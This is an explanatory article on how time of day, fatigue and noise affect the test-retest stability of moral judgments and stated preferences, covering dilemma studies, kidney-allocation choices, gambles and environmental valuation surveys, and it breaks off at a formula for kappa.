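# How time of day, mood and fatigue affect moral judgments and stated preferences

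## What does it mean for a preference or moral judgment to change from moment to moment?

A person's moral judgments and stated preferences can change over hours or days even when the question stays the same. Psychologists and economists study how often this happens and whether time of day, lost sleep, mental effort, mood or hunger causes it. A moral judgment is a verdict on whether an act is right, wrong or permissible. A stated preference is what a person says they want, would choose or would pay.

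These changes matter in practice because people who rely on such answers often collect them only once. Philosophers test moral theories against verdicts on particular cases, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong observe in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022). Developers of AI systems fit models to people's moral choices, which they nearly always collect in a single survey, as Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues point out in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). Both groups treat the answers a person gives on one occasion as a record of what that person thinks.

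### One question, two answers

Suppose Ruth takes a survey on Monday morning in which she has to choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The pair is much like those that Boerstler and colleagues showed their participants. The first patient would gain ten years of life from a transplant, supports an elderly relative and has waited five years. The second would gain twenty years, supports nobody and has waited three. Ruth picks the first patient. On Thursday night she sees the same pair and picks the second. This change from one side to the other is a reversal. If she had still favoured the first patient, but less strongly, her answer would have shifted without reversing.

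One possible explanation is that Ruth was tired on Thursday, and that tiredness pushes her towards whichever choice takes less thought. That would be a state effect, a predictable shift caused by a temporary condition, and it would probably return with the condition. Or the change may have had no identifiable cause. The two patients seem to her about equally deserving, and she could have chosen either one on either day. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, introduced the term "occasion noise" for this kind of variation in their book *Noise* (2021).

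Ruth may also have talked to a friend on dialysis on Tuesday and concluded that years of life should count for more than years of waiting. That would be a reasoned change, one she can trace to new information, argument or reflection. Finally, the two questions may have differed. If Ruth learned before Thursday that a second kidney would arrive within the week, she was judging a different situation. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong give the example of promises. Nobody objects if someone thinks one promise ought to be broken and another kept because keeping the first would do great harm, but people do object if someone reaches opposite verdicts on the same promise in the same circumstances without learning anything new in between.

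Ruth's two answers are not enough to show which explanation is right. Kahneman told the interviewer in UNSW's *Daniel Kahneman on 'noise'* (2021), "We cannot identify noise in a particular judgement"; it shows up only in sets of judgments. A third answer from Ruth would help. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reason that a change made for reasons should generally last, so if Ruth switches back to the first patient a week later, the talk with her friend becomes a less likely explanation. Switching back would not rule out the talk, since she may have changed her mind twice.

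How much a reversal matters also depends on the kind of question. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong contrast a diner who orders pasta one day and pizza the next with someone who calls capital punishment immoral one day and denies it the next. The diner doesn't have to explain the change, but most people would expect the other person to. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) separates "legitimate" changes in moral reasoning from those due to fatigue or wandering attention, though deciding whether a particular changed answer deserves weight is harder than this distinction makes it seem.

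### Judging, preferring and behaving

Boerstler and colleagues deliberately asked participants who *should* receive the kidney rather than who they would give it to. Ruth might think the first patient should have it but admit that she would give it to the second, who is her neighbour. Her first answer is a moral judgment and her second is a stated preference, and tiredness could change one without changing the other.

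Moral behaviour is distinct from moral judgment. In a typical cheating experiment, researchers pay participants for each puzzle they say they solved, so participants can earn more by inflating their scores. Much of the best-known evidence on tiredness and time of day comes from measuring this kind of cheating. A participant who cheats at ten at night may think cheating is just as wrong as she did at breakfast, but have less self-control. A rise in cheating is therefore weak evidence about moral judgment unless the researchers also asked participants for their judgments.

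Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that people may take survey dilemmas less seriously than real ones. If so, some of the variation in survey answers would be measurement error, and people's real-life judgments could be steadier than their survey answers.

### What "occasion noise" covers

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein wrote mainly about professionals, and their scheme is easiest to follow with judges who pass sentence. Level noise is the variation in how harsh judges are overall, and pattern noise is the variation in how they respond to particular cases. Part of pattern noise is stable, as when one judge is always hard on a certain type of crime. The rest is occasion noise, which comes from whatever is going on when the judge decides. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the scheme to cancer doctors, lists fatigue and time pressure among the sources of occasion noise.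 It also explains that the square of total noise equals the square of level noise plus the square of pattern noise. If level noise were three months of prison and pattern noise were four, total noise would be five months.

In a podcast interview for the University of Chicago, Sunstein described a judge who is more lenient because the local football team has won. This shift is a state effect because it has a known cause and direction, but Sunstein and his coauthors still count it as noise. Occasion noise therefore includes every difference between a person's answers that reflects no relevant difference between the occasions, whether or not anyone can predict it.

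Critics have noticed how much depends here on the word "relevant". *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, objects that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation from the start, and so avoid asking what makes variation unwanted. The objection is fair, because calling Ruth's Thursday answer noise assumes that she had no good reason for it.

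### A model with three parts

A simple model keeps the predictable and unpredictable parts of an answer separate:

answer = lasting position + state effect + noise

The division of an answer into a lasting part, a state effect and noise follows latent state-trait theory, a branch of psychological measurement. *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* defines the lasting part as a person's true average. For Ruth, this is the average of the answers she would give across the situations in which she might be asked. The state effect is the difference between that average and her average answer in one particular situation, such as late on a working day, and noise is whatever remains.

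Suppose Ruth answers on a scale from −50 (strongly for the second patient) to +50 (strongly for the first), and her lasting position is +4. On Monday a good night's sleep adds 1 and noise adds 2, so she answers +7. On Thursday tiredness subtracts 5 and noise subtracts 3, so she answers −4 and now favors the second patient. Someone with a lasting position of +30 and the same changes would answer +33 and +22, favoring the first patient on both days.

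In this model, when a person changes their mind for a reason, their lasting position changes. Over a few days, the model treats this position as fixed, which is convenient but sometimes false. If the situation really differs between two answers, the model does not apply, because the person has answered two different questions.

Across a group of people, each part has a variance, the usual measure of spread (the average squared distance from the mean). Reliability is the share of the total that comes from lasting differences between people:

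reliability = variance of lasting positions ÷ total variance

If lasting positions in a group have a variance of 60, state effects 15 and noise 25, the total variance is 100 and the reliability is 60 ÷ 100, or 0.60. The other 40% of the variance in a single measurement comes from state effects and noise, which would differ on another day.

Technical papers may use these terms differently. *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory* (Nacke and Mayer, 2025) calls this ratio "consistency". Its "reliability" also counts state effects as signal, which would give 75 ÷ 100, or 0.75, for the same group. That definition makes sense for a questionnaire on how anxious people feel right now. It makes less sense when the aim is to learn what people think beyond tonight, so state effects count against reliability here.

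Reliability can be low even if people are not fickle. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, stresses that the ratio depends on how much people differ from one another as well as on how noisy their answers are. If the group above were replaced with a more like-minded one whose lasting positions had a variance of only 20, with everything else unchanged, reliability would fall to 20 ÷ 60, about 0.33, although no individual would be less steady.

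Researchers cannot observe lasting positions directly, so they usually estimate reliability with the test-retest correlation. They question the same people twice and calculate how closely the two sets of answers correlate. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept exactly the same relative position. In the model, this correlation equals the reliability if people's states on the two days are unrelated. If each participant were in the same state both times, whether rested or exhausted, the effect of that state would be counted as part of the lasting position, and the correlation in the example would be 0.75. Psychometricians often accept 0.70 as adequate, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that this is only a convention.

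For a single person, the natural measure is response stability, which is how often they give their most common answer when shown the same choice repeatedly. If Ruth saw the pair ten times and chose the first patient eight times, her stability would be 80%. With two options, stability cannot fall below 50%.

### Why the same people have to answer twice

Many studies of time of day use a between-person design, in which one group answers questions in the morning and another in the afternoon. If researchers assign people to the sessions at random, the difference between the two groups' averages is a fair estimate of the average effect of time of day. But when people choose their own session, early risers may fill the morning one, and the difference may reflect the kinds of people in each group.

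A survey that questions each person once cannot show how much any one person's answers vary, even if it randomly assigns people to the morning or afternoon. People in one town might disagree widely but never change their answers, so that differences in their lasting positions account for the whole variance of 100. In a second town, everyone might have the same lasting position, while each person's answers vary from day to day with a variance of 100. The survey could produce identical results in both towns, morning and afternoon, because a single answer contains no information about what the same person would have said at another time.

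The average can also hide effects that cancel out. If late evening shifts the judgments of "larks", who are most alert early in the day, five points in one direction and those of "owls" five points in the other, the average for a group with equal numbers of each stays the same even though everyone's judgment has changed.

Researchers can distinguish the two towns with a within-person design, which tests the same people repeatedly. At the second session, the test-retest correlation would be 1 in the first town and about 0 in the second. But two sessions with one question each can't separate state effects from noise. That also requires several questions or repeats within a session, because a state tends to move a person's answers together while it lasts, whereas noise affects each answer separately. This takes a lot of data. Nacke and Mayer illustrate their method with 114 working adults who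 rated themselves on six adjectives twice each weekday for two weeks. The average participant answered on between 11 and 12 of the 20 possible occasions.

People who answer the same question more than once may remember it and repeat their earlier answer to be consistent, which would make them look steadier than they are.

### Averages and individuals can part ways

Studies of state effects usually report a standardised difference (d or g), which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In the group with a total variance of 100, the standard deviation is 10, so a state that shifts everyone's score by two points has a d of 0.2.

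A shift like that may reverse few people's preferences. Suppose the group clearly favours the first patient, with an average of +15 and scores that follow a bell curve. About 7% of people favour the second patient. If everybody's score then rises by two points in the late evening, the average becomes +17 and the share who favour the second patient falls to between 4% and 5%, so roughly two people in a hundred have switched to the first patient.

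Suppose a second group has the same spread and the same reliability of 0.60, but an average of exactly zero, and is questioned twice with no common shift. The average stays at zero, but under the same bell-curve assumption, about 30% of people change sides between the two sessions, half of them in each direction. A researcher who compared only the averages would miss these changes.

Krajcsi describes a well-known laboratory case of the same split, the Stroop task, in which people take longer to name the colour of the ink when the word spells out a different colour. The slowdown is consistent enough to show up in small samples, yet the size of a person's slowdown on one day is often a poor guide to its size on another. Neither a strong average effect nor high reliability implies the other.

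The standardised difference also depends on the study's design. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (Karvelis and Diaconescu, 2025) shows that noise shrinks the figure in comparisons between groups because it widens the spread in the denominator. The observed value is the true value times the square root of the reliability. The two-point shift would be 0.26 if divided by the spread of lasting differences alone, and noise lowers it to 0.20. In studies that compare people with themselves, some researchers divide by the spread of individual *changes* instead. If the test-retest correlation were 0.90, the same two points would then give a d of about 0.45. Figures from the two designs therefore need to be converted before they are compared.

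### Which findings reach print

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list tiredness, drunkenness and a nearby smelly bin as possible influences on moral judgment, and for each they cite studies that found an effect and studies that point the other way. Publication bias is one reason later studies so often contradict early findings. Researchers are more likely to submit studies that found an effect, and journals are more likely to accept them. The average published effect is then larger than the true one, sometimes much larger. Suppose the true effect of a temporary state is d = 0.2, and many laboratories each test it with 25 people per group. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, only estimates above roughly 0.57 would count as evidence for the effect. If journals published only those, every published estimate would be nearly three times the true effect or more, even if no laboratory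 had done anything wrong.

For a registered report, the journal reviews the hypotheses and planned analysis and accepts the paper before anyone knows the results, so a null finding is published like any other. Researchers also cannot quietly switch to whichever analysis produces an effect. When a registered report disagrees with many older, smaller studies about a state effect, the report usually deserves more trust, provided that it measured the same thing in a comparable way.

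## How often do people answer the same moral question differently a few days later?

Researchers have rarely asked the same people the same moral questions twice to see whether their answers change. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong wrote up their study, they knew of only one earlier study that had addressed this directly. The few results are fairly consistent. Over a week or two, most people stay on the same side of most questions, but on a hard one about one person in seven switches sides.

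### Six dilemmas, a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used sacrificial dilemmas, scenarios that ask whether one person may be harmed to save several others. In one, poisonous gas is leaking into a room with five workers, and a bystander can push a switch that sends it into a room with one worker instead. In another, a surgeon can save five patients by killing a sixth and transplanting that patient's organs. Participants rated six such acts on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", with "Neither" in the middle, and rated them again six to eight days later. The final sample was 288 people, nearly all British, who completed both rounds and passed a check that they were reading the text.

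The test-retest correlation averaged 0.66, ranging from 0.55 for the gas dilemma to 0.74 for one in which a woman can smother her crying baby to keep soldiers from finding her and her neighbours. In the three-part model, a correlation of 0.66 means that about two-thirds of the variance in a single week's ratings came from lasting differences between people and a third from state effects and noise.

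Between the two rounds, 49% of the ratings changed. Roughly half of those changes were only in strength, such as from "Definitely should do it" to a milder answer on the same side. The rest either began or ended at "Neither" or were reversals. On average, 14% of participants reversed their verdict on a given dilemma, ranging from 8% for the transplant dilemma to 20% for the gas dilemma. The reversals were spread across many participants. While 46% never reversed a verdict, 33% reversed one of the six and 21% reversed two or more.

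When people reversed their answers, their ratings moved by an average of 3.56 points, more than half the length of the scale. That is more than would be expected from people hovering around the midpoint, since a move from 3 to 5 is enough to cross it. Reversals on the transplant dilemma were the rarest and also the largest, averaging 4.55 points. Because people otherwise changed least on this dilemma, such large reversals look more like the result of misreading the question than of facing a hard choice, though we cannot tell from the ratings alone.

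Of the ratings that changed but stayed on the same side, only 45% became more extreme, which is about what chance would produce. If participants had been surer of their views the second time, most of these ratings should have become more extreme.

### Whether people had changed their minds for reasons

Reversals that came from reflection or argument would give philosophers little to worry about, and most of them should last. To test whether they did, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the same people back for a third round after another week and analyzed the answers of 241 of them. Instead of mostly keeping their new verdicts, people who had already reversed their verdict on a dilemma had about five times the odds of reversing it between the second and third rounds as people who had not.

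That result shows that some people waver on some dilemmas, but not how much of a typical change was temporary. Rehren (2020) reports a more direct figure in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a master's thesis based on the same 241 people. For every point that a rating moved in one interval, it tended to move 0.39 points in the opposite direction in the other. The expected figure would be zero if every change were permanent, and 0.5 if ratings changed only because of noise. It would be 0.5 because, on average, half of a change comes from noise in the earlier answer and half from noise in the later one, and only the later half remains to be undone. Assuming answers were equally noisy each week, about four-fifths of the variance in the changes was temporary.

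A temporary change in answers is not necessarily random, because a participant who was exhausted in the second week and rested in the other two would also have changed their answers and then changed them back.

Participants' own accounts also suggest that few reversals came from further thought or discussion. Nearly half (46.5%) said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them with someone outside the study, but only 16% said they had changed their mind about any as a result. Those who said so accounted for 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds. Even this figure is generous, because it includes all of a person's reversals when the person may have changed their mind about only one dilemma. However, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge, people often misjudge why they changed an answer. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about actively open-minded thinking,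 which measures willingness to revise beliefs in the face of contrary evidence, were no more likely than low scorers to reverse a verdict.

### The same correlation, read two ways

The earlier study, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer and colleagues, 2017), asked adults whether five sacrificial acts were morally appropriate, yes or no, and repeated the questions at least eight days later. The correlation was again 0.66. Helzer and colleagues took this as evidence that people are highly consistent, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong treat nearly the same evidence as a problem for moral philosophy.

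The two figures measure different things. Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's answers to the five dilemmas and then correlated the averages, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated the ratings of each dilemma separately and then averaged the correlations. Averaging a person's answers cancels some of the noise in them, so the first method would normally give a higher correlation. It did not, so the individual yes-or-no answers in the earlier study were probably less stable than 0.66 suggests, although a yes or no also records less information than a seven-point rating.

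A person's general readiness to sacrifice one person to save many seems fairly durable. In two further studies, Helzer and colleagues found near-perfect consistency when they combined many judgments from each person. A single judgment is a less reliable guide. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that some researchers classify people as more or less utilitarian from one dilemma, and that about one person in seven would be classified differently a week later.

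### Are dilemmas unusually unstable?

Sacrificial dilemmas are meant to pull people in both directions, so Rehren expected verdicts on them to be less stable than other moral judgments. He compared them with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In half of the questionnaire, people rate their agreement with general statements, such as that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person could do. Three research teams had each given the questionnaire to the same people more than once, and one team had done so three times. The table shows how the correlations between scores from different occasions varied across the five concerns.

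| Team | Time between answers | People | Lowest and highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry and colleagues | 30 days | 137 | 0.46 (fairness) to 0.75 (purity) |
| Graham and colleagues | 37 days | 123 | 0.68 (fairness) to 0.82 (purity) |
| Hatemi and colleagues | 1 year | 127 | 0.73 (fairness) to 0.83 (purity) |
| Hatemi and colleagues | 2.5 years | 127 | 0.68 (authority) to 0.73 (purity) |

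The dilemmas fall within this range, at 0.66 and then 0.74 between the second and third rounds, so general principles were not clearly more stable than judgments about particular cases.

Rehren reanalysed the data from Hatemi and colleagues and found that, depending on the moral concern, 10% to 15% of people reversed their answer to a typical statement over one year and 13% to 20% over two and a half years. In the dilemmas study, 14% reversed in a single week. If people reversed mainly because they gradually adopted new views, there should have been many more reversals over a year than over a week. The similar rates suggest that most of the reversals would show up at almost any retest, however soon. The comparison is rough because the people, questions and scales all differed. The sample can make a large difference, as the table shows, since one team found lower correlations after a month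 than another did after two and a half years.

### Choosing between the same kidney patients

Two or three answers per person are too few to tell us much about how consistent any individual is. Boerstler and colleagues collected many more by asking participants to make choices like Ruth's between kidney patients, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Most were generated at random, but six pairs appeared in every session. The researchers had designed three of these to be uncontroversial and three to divide opinion. To make the repeated pairs harder to recognise, they swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of the details.

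The analysis of Study Two, the larger of the two experiments, covered 52 people who had answered at least half of the questions. Response stability averaged 99.0% to 99.6% on the uncontroversial pairs, and 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% on the controversial ones. Individuals ranged from 50%, the lowest possible score, to 100%, but only five of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six pairs. In Study One, which had simpler descriptions and 19 participants, stability was between 90% and 95% on the three pairs meant to be controversial, and only the least stable of these pairs clearly divided the participants.

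The stability of 86% can't be compared directly with the 14% of people who reversed in the dilemmas study, because they are different quantities. Someone who picks the first patient 86% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions with a probability of 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%. The average across participants is somewhat lower, around 20%, because some of them never changed their answers and others changed constantly. The controversial kidney pairs were therefore about as unstable as the gas dilemma, the least stable of the six.

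On the controversial pairs, participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice than when they repeated it (on average, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair, and 12.4 against 9.1 and 11.4 against 10.0 for the others), so the changed answers did not come from haste. Accidental selections were also an unlikely cause, because participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of cases. The number of details people had to compare did not seem to matter either, since one of the uncontroversial pairs differed in all five respects and still had a stability of 99%.

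Stability depended more on how close the choice was for each participant. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each detail, then used those weights to calculate a priority score for every patient. On the controversial pairs, people's answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were nearly equal under their own weights. The correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43.

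### How a near-tie produces changed answers

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to describe choices between two options. A patient's score is the sum of that patient's details, each multiplied by the weight the person gives it. The chance that the person chooses patient A over patient B then depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(chooses A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

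Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718. When the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. It approaches 100% as A pulls ahead.

Ruth's pair from the previous section has the same life years, dependants and waiting times as one of the controversial pairs in Study Two. Patient A has ten life years, one dependant and five years of waiting, while patient B has twenty life years, no dependants and three years of waiting. Suppose Ruth gives a weight of 0.15 to each life year, 1.2 to each dependant and 0.2 to each year of waiting, and ignores the patients' body weight and working hours, which the real pairs also listed.

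- Score of A: (10 × 0.15) + (1 × 1.2) + (5 × 0.2) = 3.7
- Score of B: (20 × 0.15) + (0 × 1.2) + (3 × 0.2) = 3.6

The difference is 0.1, so Ruth has about a 52% chance of choosing A. If she sees the pair on two days and nothing about her has changed, she has an almost 50% chance of giving different answers.

In one of the uncontroversial pairs, patient A would gain twenty years, supports two relatives and has waited five years, while patient B would gain five years, supports nobody and has waited three. With the same weights, A scores 6.4 and B scores 1.35. Ruth chooses A more than 99% of the time, so she will very rarely contradict herself, although she is as noisy a judge as before.

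State effects such as tiredness also change choices more when the options are nearly tied. If tiredness lowered the weight Ruth gives to each dependant from 1.2 to 0.8, her chance of choosing A in the hard pair would fall from 52% to 43%, so she would lean towards B. In the easy pair it would fall by less than one percentage point. The formula treats all unexplained variation as chance, whether it comes from real randomness, a bad night's sleep or happening to think about the waiting list first.

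For most participants, the controversial pairs were less close than Ruth's. Participants chose A in her pair 53% of the time overall, but a stability of 86% corresponds to a score difference of about 1.8 for a typical individual. The near-even split came mostly from disagreement between participants and only partly from individuals changing their answers.

The evidence for this explanation is partly circular, because Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights from all of their answers, including those to the repeated pairs. Scaling every person's weights to the same overall size reduced the problem. Keswani and colleagues later ran a similar study with more than 400 people and found that answers changed 6% to 20% of the time. They estimated the weights only from pairs that weren't repeated, and also found that closer pairs were less stable. It's also debatable whether changing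 an answer to a tie is inconsistent. Boerstler and colleagues observe that someone who is indifferent between two patients may pick either one each time while following the same strategy.

### Comparing whole sessions

Six pairs are a small sample of anyone's views, so Boerstler and colleagues also used the other pairs. For each session, they trained a statistical model to predict the participant's choices from the patients' details. They then used the models to predict choices for all 5.76 million possible pairs and counted how often two models of the same person agreed. In Study Two, models that combined many simple decision trees agreed on an average of 79.6% of pairs.

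Much of the disagreement comes from the limits of the test rather than changes in the person. The researchers ran the same test on simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule (the longest wait first, then the most dependants, and so on through the list). Models of these participants agreed only 88.6% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to pin down even a fixed rule. Agreement for real participants was nine percentage points lower, and this gap is better evidence of inconsistency than the full twenty-point gap from perfect agreement. Even nine points may be too high, because people with more complicated rules are harder to model.

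Models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time, only about six points less than models of the same person. Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that the gap was so small, but the two comparisons used different amounts of data. To compare different people, they trained each model on all of a person's sessions, usually several hundred answers. To compare a person with themselves, they trained each model on a single session. More data generally gives a more accurate model, so the gap would probably have been larger with equal amounts.

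### How much could be due to the day?

People can contradict themselves within ten minutes, and such a quick change is not evidence that time of day, mood or fatigue affects their answers. To measure the effect of the day, researchers would need to compare how often answers change within a session with how often they change between days. Suppose people gave different answers to a hard pair 15% of the time when they saw it twice in one sitting, and 20% of the time when they saw it on two different days. Only the extra five percentage points could be due to the day, and they would include any reasoned changes made overnight. Memory could also exaggerate the gap, because people are more likely to recognise a pair they saw a few minutes ago and repeat their earlier answer.

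Boerstler and colleagues could have made this comparison in Study Two, because they showed each repeated pair twice in every session to test stability within sessions. A session took roughly ten minutes, at eight or nine seconds an answer, so a person's state would usually change little during it. But the stability figures in the paper and its appendices pool repeats within a session with repeats across sessions. Keswani and colleagues also repeated pairs within sessions and pooled the answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked about each dilemma only once per round, so their data cannot be used to separate the two kinds of repeat.

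In the dilemmas and kidney studies, researchers did not vary time of day, mood or fatigue, or test whether these predicted changed answers, so neither study isolates their effect. They might explain a large share of the reversals or almost none. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that future studies record people's circumstances each time they answer.

### Careless answers and remembered ones

Some of the changes may reflect inattention rather than moral judgment. In the dilemmas study, 68 of the 356 people who returned for the second round failed the attention check. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong excluded them, but one check per round will not catch everyone whose mind wanders. Only 8% of people reversed their answer on the transplant dilemma, so if lapses were equally common on every dilemma, they could explain at most about eight of the 20 percentage points of reversals on the gas dilemma.

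The kidney study has a better control for careless answers. On the uncontroversial pairs, participants departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time. Someone who clicks without looking would do so about half the time, so at most about 2% of answers can have been that careless. Careless clicks at that rate would account for about one of the 12 to 14 percentage points of instability on the controversial pairs. Half-hearted reading is harder to rule out, because a glance is enough to answer an uncontroversial pair consistently, but it fits poorly with the extra seconds participants spent when they departed from their usual choice.

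Memory has the opposite effect and makes people look more consistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between the first two rounds to make recognition less likely. This can't have worked completely, because many participants said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between rounds. Among the 241 people who completed all three rounds, the correlation rose from 0.67 between the first two to 0.74 between the last two, and reversals fell from 14% to 12%. People may have been settling into a view, or they may have remembered more of their earlier answers. In Study Two, participants saw each repeated pair up to twenty times. If some of them recognised a pair and stuck to their earlier choice, hard choices of this kind are less stable than the figures of 86% to 88% suggest.

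## How stable are choices about money, risk and public goods?

People's answers to moral questions are about as stable as their answers on many other subjects. When researchers repeat questions about gambles, savings or environmental policy, the share of answers that change is similar to the share for moral questions, and sometimes larger.

### The same gamble, minutes apart

Gambles are a useful comparison because they raise no moral question and can be played for real money, which gives people a reason to choose carefully. *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024) tested people on pairs of gambles with outcomes between losing £1 and winning £5. Each of the 155 people in the analysis saw every pair four times in one session, and a computer then played out one of their choices. Any two answers to the same pair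 matched 80.7% of the time, so they differed about 19% of the time. That is close to the roughly 20% for the controversial kidney pairs, and higher than the 14% of people who reversed their verdict on a sacrificial dilemma after a week.

Researchers have known about this inconsistency for over 70 years. Spicer and colleagues list many earlier experiments, including a well-known one by Hey and Orme (1994) in which people faced each choice twice. Hey (2001) later had 53 students make a similar set of choices five times over a few days, and 89.8% of their answers matched from one round to the next. Hey's students changed fewer answers over several days than the other group did within a single session.

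Spicer and colleagues tested whether people's choices change within a session because of the questions that come just before. For example, a £3 prize may look generous after several £1 prizes but stingy after several £5 ones. They repeated the same pairs of gambles, keeping the order the same in some rounds and changing it in others, but people were no more consistent when the order matched. As with the kidney patients, people changed their answers less when the options were further apart, in this case when the two gambles differed more in their average payout.

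### Saying and doing

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 young adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking, and 109 of them repeated the measures six months later. Some measures asked people to describe themselves, for example by saying whether they generally take risks or avoid them. Others asked how often they smoke, gamble or do other risky things. The rest were behavioural tasks, such as pumping up a simulated balloon to earn money before it bursts. The test-retest correlation averaged 0.68 for the self-descriptions, 0.65 for the frequency questions and 0.46 for the tasks.

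The tasks picked up about as much variation between people as the self-descriptions did, so people being more alike on the tasks does not explain the difference in stability. Frey and colleagues suggest that people describe themselves by drawing on remembered episodes from their lives, which change little from month to month, whereas in a task they have to work out a response to an unfamiliar set-up. The sums of money may also have been too small to engage them.

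The average correlation between the self-descriptions and the tasks was only 0.06, so they can't both be good measures of one thing. Self-descriptions might be stable only because people hold a fixed picture of themselves, accurate or not. Frey and colleagues doubt this, and point to research on impulsivity in which people's self-descriptions correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks.

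With far more data, the gap in reliability between what people say about themselves and what they do in tasks looks wider. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled long-running surveys of 579,114 people and estimated reliability at 0.61 for self-descriptions and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Reliability averaged 0.60 for reports of how often people do risky things, but ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for unethical behaviour.

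Patience, too, seems more stable in groups than in individuals. Meier and Sprenger (2015, *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*) ran an experiment at a free tax-help centre in Boston in two consecutive years. Participants made 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller sum sooner, and one in ten received the money from one of their choices. As a group, people chose almost identically in both years. But among the 203 who took part twice and gave orderly answers, the correlation between years was only about 0.5, and 43% switched from the sooner to the later payment at exactly the same point both times. Changes in income, employment or family did not predict whose answers had changed.

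These results are typical. *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) reviewed the experiments that had questioned the same people more than once. In studies with at least 100 people, the correlations ran from 0.13 to 0.55 for risk and from 0.09 to 0.68 for patience. The correlation of 0.66 for individual moral dilemmas is above the whole range for risk and near the top of the range for patience, although many of these studies waited much longer than a week to retest people. Neither a longer wait nor real money made an obvious difference to the correlations.

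Publication bias probably makes preferences look steadier than they are, because studies that find no correlation between people's answers in different years tend to go unpublished. Chuang and Schechter published an exception, a study that followed households in rural Paraguay for most of a decade. People's choices in risk experiments had a correlation of about zero over time, while their answers to survey questions about social preferences were quite stable. The participants had a median of five years' schooling, and Chuang and Schechter suspect that many found the experiments hard to follow, so some of the instability in behavioural tasks may be due to misunderstanding.

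### What people would pay for clean water

Clean rivers are not sold in a market, so economists who want to know how much the public values them have to ask. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes one method, contingent valuation, in which researchers present survey respondents with an imaginary market. They explain what the good is, who would provide it and how people would pay, then ask respondents how much they would be willing to pay.

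In the other method, the discrete choice experiment, researchers infer a value from people's choices instead of asking for it directly. People choose among packages that differ in several respects, including price, and researchers estimate how much weight they give to each. Suppose cleaner water adds 1 to a package's score and each franc on the annual bill subtracts 0.01. A household would then pay up to 100 francs a year for cleaner water, because 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. Because the value is a ratio, small changes in the weights can change it considerably. If each franc subtracted 0.0125 instead, the value would drop to 80 francs.

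In *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016) asked Swiss residents about removing traces of medicines, pesticides and other chemicals from waste water. Participants chose six times between two clean-up plans and no change, and answered the same questions again after six months and two years. In the original survey, 250 people also saw their first choice again a few minutes later. In *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012) asked 172 people in Germany about wind farms. In *Temporal stability of preferences and willingness to pay*, Schaafsma, Brouwer and colleagues (2014) asked about natural areas.

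| Study | Subject | Time between answers | Identical choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brouwer and colleagues | Waste water | A few minutes | 80% |
| Brouwer and colleagues | Waste water | 6 months | 63% |
| Liebe and colleagues | Wind farms | 11 months | 59% |
| Schaafsma and colleagues | Natural areas | 1 year | 57% |
| Brouwer and colleagues | Waste water | 2 years | 59% |

The Swiss study compares answers given minutes apart with answers given on different days, a comparison missing from the research on moral judgment. After six months, 37% of choices had changed, but 20% changed within a few minutes. More than half of the inconsistency therefore required no change of day. Temporary states, new circumstances and reasoned changes together can explain only the remaining 17 percentage points. Memory may exaggerate even that gap, since people can repeat an answer they remember giving minutes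 earlier. The comparison is also rough, because only the first of the six choices came up twice in one survey.

Shares of identical choices are only comparable when the number of options is the same. Someone who picks at random will match their earlier answer half the time with two options but a third of the time with three. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

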